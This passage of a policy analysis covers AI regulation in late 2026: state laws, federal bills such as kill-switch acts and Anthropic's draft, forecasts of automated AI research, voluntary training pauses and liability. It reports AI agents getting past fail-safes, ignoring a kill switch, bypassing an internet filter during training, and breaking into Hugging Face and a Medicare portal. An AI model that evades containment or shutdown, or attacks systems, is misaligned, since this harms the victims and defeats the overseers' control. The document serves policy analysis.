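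She also proposes "regulatory markets", in which private firms compete to develop better ways of regulating AI. California's SB 813 resembles this, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts behind the November recommendations. Under these, the state would set the standards and licensed private verifiers would work out how to test them. Verifiers might compete to please developers, so the experts also want the state to be able to revoke verifiers' licences. The claim that ordinary law cannot cope is therefore best read as an argument for a different kind of law, which California may be the first to try.

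### Attempts to override the states

All of the strengthening so far has happened in the states, so a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws could undo it. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Supporters wanted one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, but the ban came without any national safety rules. Congress did not pass the ban.

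In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order to combat state AI regulation (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, and New York and Illinois both completed their AI laws after the order was issued. Pressure from Washington may still have led some legislators to seek weaker requirements, though this is hard to measure.

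There is a good case for a single national law. AI models cross state borders immediately, and a federal agency could afford more experts than Illinois can. Salib objected to the timing, because Congress can always override the state laws later if they become a burden and doesn't have to do so before it has a replacement. That still seems right with three similar state laws in force or on the way.

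A weak national law may now be a bigger threat than an outright ban. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees President Trump's veto as an opening for "light-touch" federal regulation, because a stricter bill would not survive it. If Congress passed something like SB 53 and also barred the states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits and California could not adopt its experts' recommendations. Congress would then have to make any later improvements itself, which is what ARI fears.

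### How many votes would a federal law need?

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, and they gained 42 seats in winning back the House, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, puts their House total at 250 or more. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but a Senate minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and a president's veto is even harder to overcome.

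| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto, in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto, in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |

It seems possible to win over four Republican senators. Wiblin names three who have led on AI, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, and guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and about a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president.

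Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Senator Bernie Sanders still thinks Trump can be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). That may be true, but it would also make any promise to sign a bill unreliable.

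Democrats have some ways around a veto. They could attach AI rules to a bill the government needs every year, such as the defence budget, which a president is reluctant to reject. Wiblin suggests using this route to fund CAISSI properly. Senators can also question or block nominees for jobs that involve AI. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats will run the committees from January and can compel company executives to testify. Members of Congress got little from OpenAI when they asked for records in 2026, so legislators could learn much more by compelling testimony.

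Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told the same outlet that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president, and that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Wiblin also thinks an override would probably take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He wants Congress to slow AI development, so he isn't neutral, but he is less hopeful here than that goal might suggest. He advises people to draft good legislation now, because a law written in the weeks after a disaster may be popular but badly designed.

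### The rival federal bills

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers of the most powerful systems able to shut them down; let three federal officials step in | Bipartisan House bill, not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write standards for identifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents | Bipartisan House bill, not passed |
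| AI Emergency Button Act | Make developers install a way for people to shut systems down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Frontier Act | Set national testing requirements | Bill, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Require outside evaluation; let a judge block a dangerous release | Circulated by the company |
| Representative Lori Trahan's plans | Have independent experts test leading models against safety standards; clarify companies' liability | Planned for 2027 |
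| Senator Sanders's plan | Ban the development of superintelligence | Planned for 2027 |

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

Anthropic's draft is the most developed attempt by a company to write its own national rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays a report by Politico, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect its independence. If the evaluator found that a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release.

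Under the draft, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. SB 53 uses the same figures, but most of its incident clauses apply only after somebody has been hurt, while the draft is meant to prevent the harm. Unlike SB 53, the draft would also require an outside check and provide a way to stop a release.

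The thresholds are still a problem. An evaluator would have to show that a model could cause a disaster of this size before one had occurred. Current tests are better at finding individual dangerous abilities than at predicting how much damage those abilities will do. A cyberattack likely to cost $500 million would not meet the threshold. The draft also focuses on releases, so it is unclear how much it would do about a model used only inside the company.

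Another clause would prevent any other department, agency or officer in the United States from ordering a developer to stop releasing a model. If this includes state officials, it would rule out much of California's proposed shutdown power. Congress could drop this clause and keep the useful parts of the draft. Anthropic says the bill reflects policies it has promoted openly since June, and the company would itself have to obey the law. But a company that expects regulation has an interest in dealing with only one department and one court.

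The kill-switch bills have a different weakness, which is that nobody presses a switch until they notice something is wrong. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. This supports Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's view on monitoring, which Giella reports he would prefer to make mandatory. Gates also told NBC News that models could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. Tom's Hardware describes a case that partly contradicts him, in which an OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and did not respond to a kill switch, and someone eventually had to stop it by hand. The switch may therefore be needed as well.

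### What would show that the laws are strengthening?

More states copying SB 53 would not be enough, and neither would another set of recommendations or another voluntary accord. Better evidence would be one of the following:

- California passes a minimum safety standard that a company cannot lower by rewriting its framework.
- A state widens its definition of an incident and then receives reports of near misses that the press had not already found.
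- An auditor in Illinois reports a serious failing, and the developer has to correct it before it continues.
- A court or the European Commission orders a developer to change how it trains, tests or releases a model.
- Congress gives its testing centre a secure budget, a legal right of access and a duty to publish.

Signs that the laws are getting weaker are just as easy to spot. Legislators might cut the fines while negotiating a bill, as they did in New York, or postpone the start dates, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. Congress might replace the state laws with a national one that doesn't require audits.

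California will be the first real test. Its legislature has a detailed plan, an incoming governor who supports at least part of it, and a year of break-ins to cite. If the legislature finishes its 2027 session without requiring outside testing or widening the duty to report incidents, it will be hard to argue that weak laws grow stronger without a disaster.

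## What do experts expect in the meantime, and what protects people until then?

Several prominent forecasters think AI systems could take over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, before or around the time Illinois receives its first compulsory audit reports. Respondents to broader surveys expect human-level AI decades later, but that is a harder milestone. Until outside checks are ready, people depend mainly on companies' own decisions to pause training or withhold models, which have so far caused only very short delays.

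### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They were made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

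The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance of a date before 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect general AI sooner. In July 2026, their forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for one that meets a stricter definition.

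Forecasts of automated AI research are earlier still. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 30% chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a system that matches the best human researchers and fully automates their work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz implies that the group now thinks such a system is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. His own estimate is somewhat below 50%.

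In September 2026, Alan Chan published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others. The paper defines an "intelligence explosion" as compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The writers took part in a personal capacity and based the date of mid-2028 only on "tentative extrapolations", according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. A simple model by METR gives a later date, 2032, which the think tank IFP cites in its recommendations on automated research.

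| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI across all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI; a more demanding version | August 2028; October 2032 |
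| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that trains a better successor alone | 30% by 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan, Hinton and others | September 2026 | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | Possibly mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | Apparently over 50% in 2027 |
| METR's simple model | Cited in 2026 | Automation of over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |

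### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system could do almost all AI research and still fail the panel's test because it gave mediocre tax advice or cost ten times as much as a good tax adviser. For anyone planning oversight, automated research is the more urgent milestone, because a model could break into a hospital's computers or help build a more dangerous model before it masters every office job.

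The forecasters also had different evidence. The panel answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, and about six months before METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't fully check those conclusions.

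METR's finding seems to conflict with Epoch AI's independent tests, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP. This may be partly because METR could include unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the acceleration appears only when those models are in the data. If he is right, outsiders who rely on public models will tend to notice a speed-up late.

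One of the panel's forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR announced that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached that success rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings in task length, which would happen by early 2027 even if each doubling took seven months. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend.

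Experts also disagree about what would happen after AI took over the research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this in July 2025. Some observers saw AI's growing role as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The argument for an explosion is that a developer could run AI systems equivalent to millions of expert researchers on computers it already has, while only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. These systems could build a better model, which would then do better research. Chan and his co-authors estimate that progress could be ten times faster after about a year and a half if nothing got in the way, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). A year's progress would then take about five weeks.

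But several things could slow or prevent such an explosion. Millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the available chips, and training a large model takes three months or more. Useful data may run short. IFP notes that fully automating AI research might only maintain the current rate of progress, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Chan and his co-authors themselves say that the explosion has not begun.

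Clark and Pachocki help run companies that profit if people believe AI will soon be extremely capable, but they can also see models that most outsiders can't. That access makes their views worth taking seriously, though not conclusive. Even a close look can leave wide uncertainty, as METR's range of 1.3 to three times shows.

### How far could AI get before the auditors are ready?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A rough calculation shows how large the difference in speed between AI and political institutions could be.

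California will bar unregistered AI auditors starting in January 2029, which is 28 months after September 2026. IFP says the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, doubles roughly every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months. Over those 28 months, the horizon would double four times at the slower pace and seven times at the faster one.

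METR's last usable measurement of the length of tasks that a model completes half the time was "at least" 16 hours. The table starts from that figure and also shows the two earlier deadlines that California's governor set for the state, and January 2030, around when routine checks of every large developer might begin.

| Milestone | Months from September 2026 | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
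|---|---:|---:|---:|
| California's criteria for verifiers, May 2027 | 8 | 35 hours | 64 hours |
| California's register of auditors, probably December 2027 | 15 | 71 hours | 215 hours |
| Compulsory registration, January 2029 | 28 | 256 hours | 2,048 hours |
| Routine checks, around January 2030 | 40 | 840 hours | 16,384 hours |

By January 2029, a model could be doing tasks that take a skilled person about six weeks if AI progress continues at the slower pace, or a full year at the faster one. By the accelerated date of December 2027, it could be doing tasks that take just under two weeks at the slower pace, or a little over five weeks at the faster one.

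This calculation is not a forecast, because it assumes that the doubling time stays the same for years. METR's work at Anthropic points to faster progress, while a shortage of chips or data could slow it down. The starting figure is a lower bound from a test that is now too easy to measure the best models, and the tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers. A model that completes year-long programming tasks half the time would be extremely capable, but we couldn't infer from that whether it would be dangerous, or whether it could run a laboratory or deceive a bank.

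The calculation is more useful for judging deadlines. Moving a check forward by 13 months, from January 2029 to December 2027, makes it happen nearly two doublings sooner at the slower pace and more than three sooner at the faster one. Early preparation therefore helps most if AI improves quickly. California's earlier date brings only some of this benefit because it applies to the register and not to the duty to use it, so auditors will be able to register in December 2027 without having audited anyone.

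### What could happen before then

Amodei (2026) gives the most specific warning about the next year in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He fears that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's register is not due to open until after September 2027, when that period ends.

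Amodei arrives at this figure by combining the misalignment that OpenAI's agents showed with the greater capability he expects soon. But companies are trying to fix the misalignment, and defenders can use better models too, so the outcome is far from certain. He was also arguing for a policy when he gave the figure, though his reasoning requires only another year of fast progress, not an intelligence explosion.

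IFP expects more harmful incidents, including costlier cyberattacks, if models improve faster than companies can monitor and control them. It points to the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos. In the worst case, jumps that large could come every week or even every day, leaving defenders no time in between to repair their systems.

Mistakes could also build up as models train their successors. Clark gives the example of a method that passes on the intended behaviour with 99.9% accuracy. After 50 generations the accuracy would be about 95%, and after 500 about 60%. Real errors might cancel out or trigger a correction instead of multiplying. Still, a safeguard that looks nearly perfect in one model may be inadequate for a long chain of them.

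Current protections are only modestly reassuring. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) described technical safeguards as improving but still imperfect, and the summer's break-ins have since exposed more gaps in them.

Expert forecasts range from hopeful to dire. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, but considers this unlikely.

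None of these forecasts gives a date by which auditors or regulators will be ready. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey, but it had only 18 participants and covered how faster AI research would affect progress and society. A forecasting panel could easily fill this gap by estimating, for example, when every frontier developer will have been examined by an outside auditor with access to its internal models. Legislators could then compare that date with the forecasts for AI itself.

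### The pauses of 2026 were real but short

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models. The first pause had therefore not solved the containment problem, although the new monitoring may have helped OpenAI notice this failure sooner than it noticed the Medicare breach.

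Anthropic also paused some riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was not a response to any incident, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, including some who lead work on capabilities.

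Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's researchers can continue their experiments while they wait, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

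Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be correct. A six-week delay may remove a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely slowing the industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The pauses gave staff time to repair known faults and showed that a company can stop expensive work without a court order. But each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Because voluntary pauses depend on a company's willingness and its rivals' progress, they may not be in place when people most need them.

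### Restricted releases protect against customers

Companies can also limit who uses a finished model. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it is better at flagging misuse. The site is hostile and reposts other people's commentary, so the details deserve some caution.

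Restricting a model's release is probably the most effective stopgap against misuse by outsiders. Criminals without an account can't ask the model for help, and a small group of known users is much easier to monitor than millions of strangers. If the first users defend important computer systems, they can also repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

Holding models back from the public does very little to protect against a model that escapes from its developer. One unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, and another got into the Medicare portal. Doing so also has political risks. IFP warns that a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Outsiders would also find it harder to see how fast AI was advancing.

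Companies therefore need to combine restricted releases with outside access to their internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting in embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and awkward.

### Whistleblowers can report only what they know

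Laws in California and Illinois protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and the EU has a confidential channel for such reports. These measures need few resources and can start working long before an audit profession exists.

Their public record in 2026 is thin. A victim, the companies and outside researchers uncovered the incidents that forced governments to act. Confidential reports may have led to action that nobody has announced. But OpenAI's staff couldn't have warned Australia in June about a breach the company didn't discover until August.

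Employees have been more influential when speaking openly. In July 2026, over 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation helped bring safety concerns to a wider public, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Such warnings can put pressure on legislators, but regulators rarely learn from them which model to examine.

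Automation may weaken this protection as well. Anthropic says AI did 26% of its research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If fewer people see how a company builds its models, fewer can notice that something is wrong.

### Lawsuits and insurance work best for medium-sized harm

Under ordinary liability law, a company that carelessly harms someone may have to pay damages. This already applies to AI developers and gives them a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. In November, Amodei wrote that new AI laws should not weaken liability law and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued. He also said that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who often criticises him, agrees on both points.

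The incentive that liability creates depends largely on the size of the harm. It is strongest when the harm is large enough to hurt the company but small enough for the company to pay. The Hugging Face attack revealed a serious danger but caused little economic damage, so paying for the victim's losses would give OpenAI little reason to change. By contrast, if a company with $100 billion in assets causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of it, and the threat of bankruptcy is no greater than if the damage were $200 billion.

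To sue, victims also have to know that they were harmed and by whom. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have learned whom to sue over the Medicare breach. Until a court decides California's case against OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, the case can influence other companies only through the threat of losing in court.

Insurance could make developers feel part of this threat earlier. An insurer that would have to pay for a cyberattack would want to inspect the developer's controls first, and it could charge a careless company more. None of the frontier AI laws in Europe, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to buy this insurance.

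Insurance against AI catastrophes would be very hard to price. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is 1%, an insurer needs $1 billion a year just to cover the expected cost, or $5 billion if the chance is 5%. Nobody has the data to know which figure is right, and one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can handle more ordinary losses, such as a data breach at one company, and covering those might encourage better security. For catastrophes, they would probably cap what they paid, leaving the public to bear the rest.

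### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Amodei wants companies to slow AI development, not stop it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable.

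An Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He wants the companies to start voluntarily because, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, "passing laws can take time". Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on, so they may need government support even for the voluntary part.

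On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. Its most original element is a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the period. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait.

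Lifland, who likes the idea, estimates that applying the 60–90-day rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day rule would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and his assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement is generous.

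Amodei's waiting period would therefore provide only a small part of the extra year or two he asks for. The rest would have to come from his last principle, under which regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific values. Until somebody does, the resulting delay could range from nothing to several years.

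Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a safety argument is good enough, and the science of assessing AI risk is still weak. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and companies could get around part of it by finding more efficient methods. IFP suggests that officials define the most dangerous kinds of automated research in advance. A company whose research met the definition would then have a reason to move staff and chips to safety work or useful products. This would give up less of AI's benefits, but the thresholds would be just as difficult to set.

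### The objections

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He has a point if the delay is long. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period of two to five months might fit within that lead, but an extra year or two would use it up unless China also slowed down. Amodei would try to widen the lead with tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models.

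That part of the plan makes cooperation harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a shared limit on the speed of AI development from people who also want to deny them chips, unless they come to fear the technology more than falling behind.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than the United States could manage alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence permanently instead of adopting the slowdown that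 Amodei proposes. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Separate decisions let each company respond to faults in its own model, but they also give an advantage to whichever company waits least. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop Google from releasing new models.

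Other critics worry about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their position. This is a good reason to prefer legislation to an agreement between companies, and Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

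The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest. Chan and his co-authors favour speed limits, but they too warn that under badly designed rules, a government could hold back every company except its favourite. Legislators can reduce this risk by publishing the thresholds in advance and letting a court review each decision to block a model. Both safeguards take time to write into law, and without them an official who blocks a model may be doing so because it is dangerous or to help a friend.
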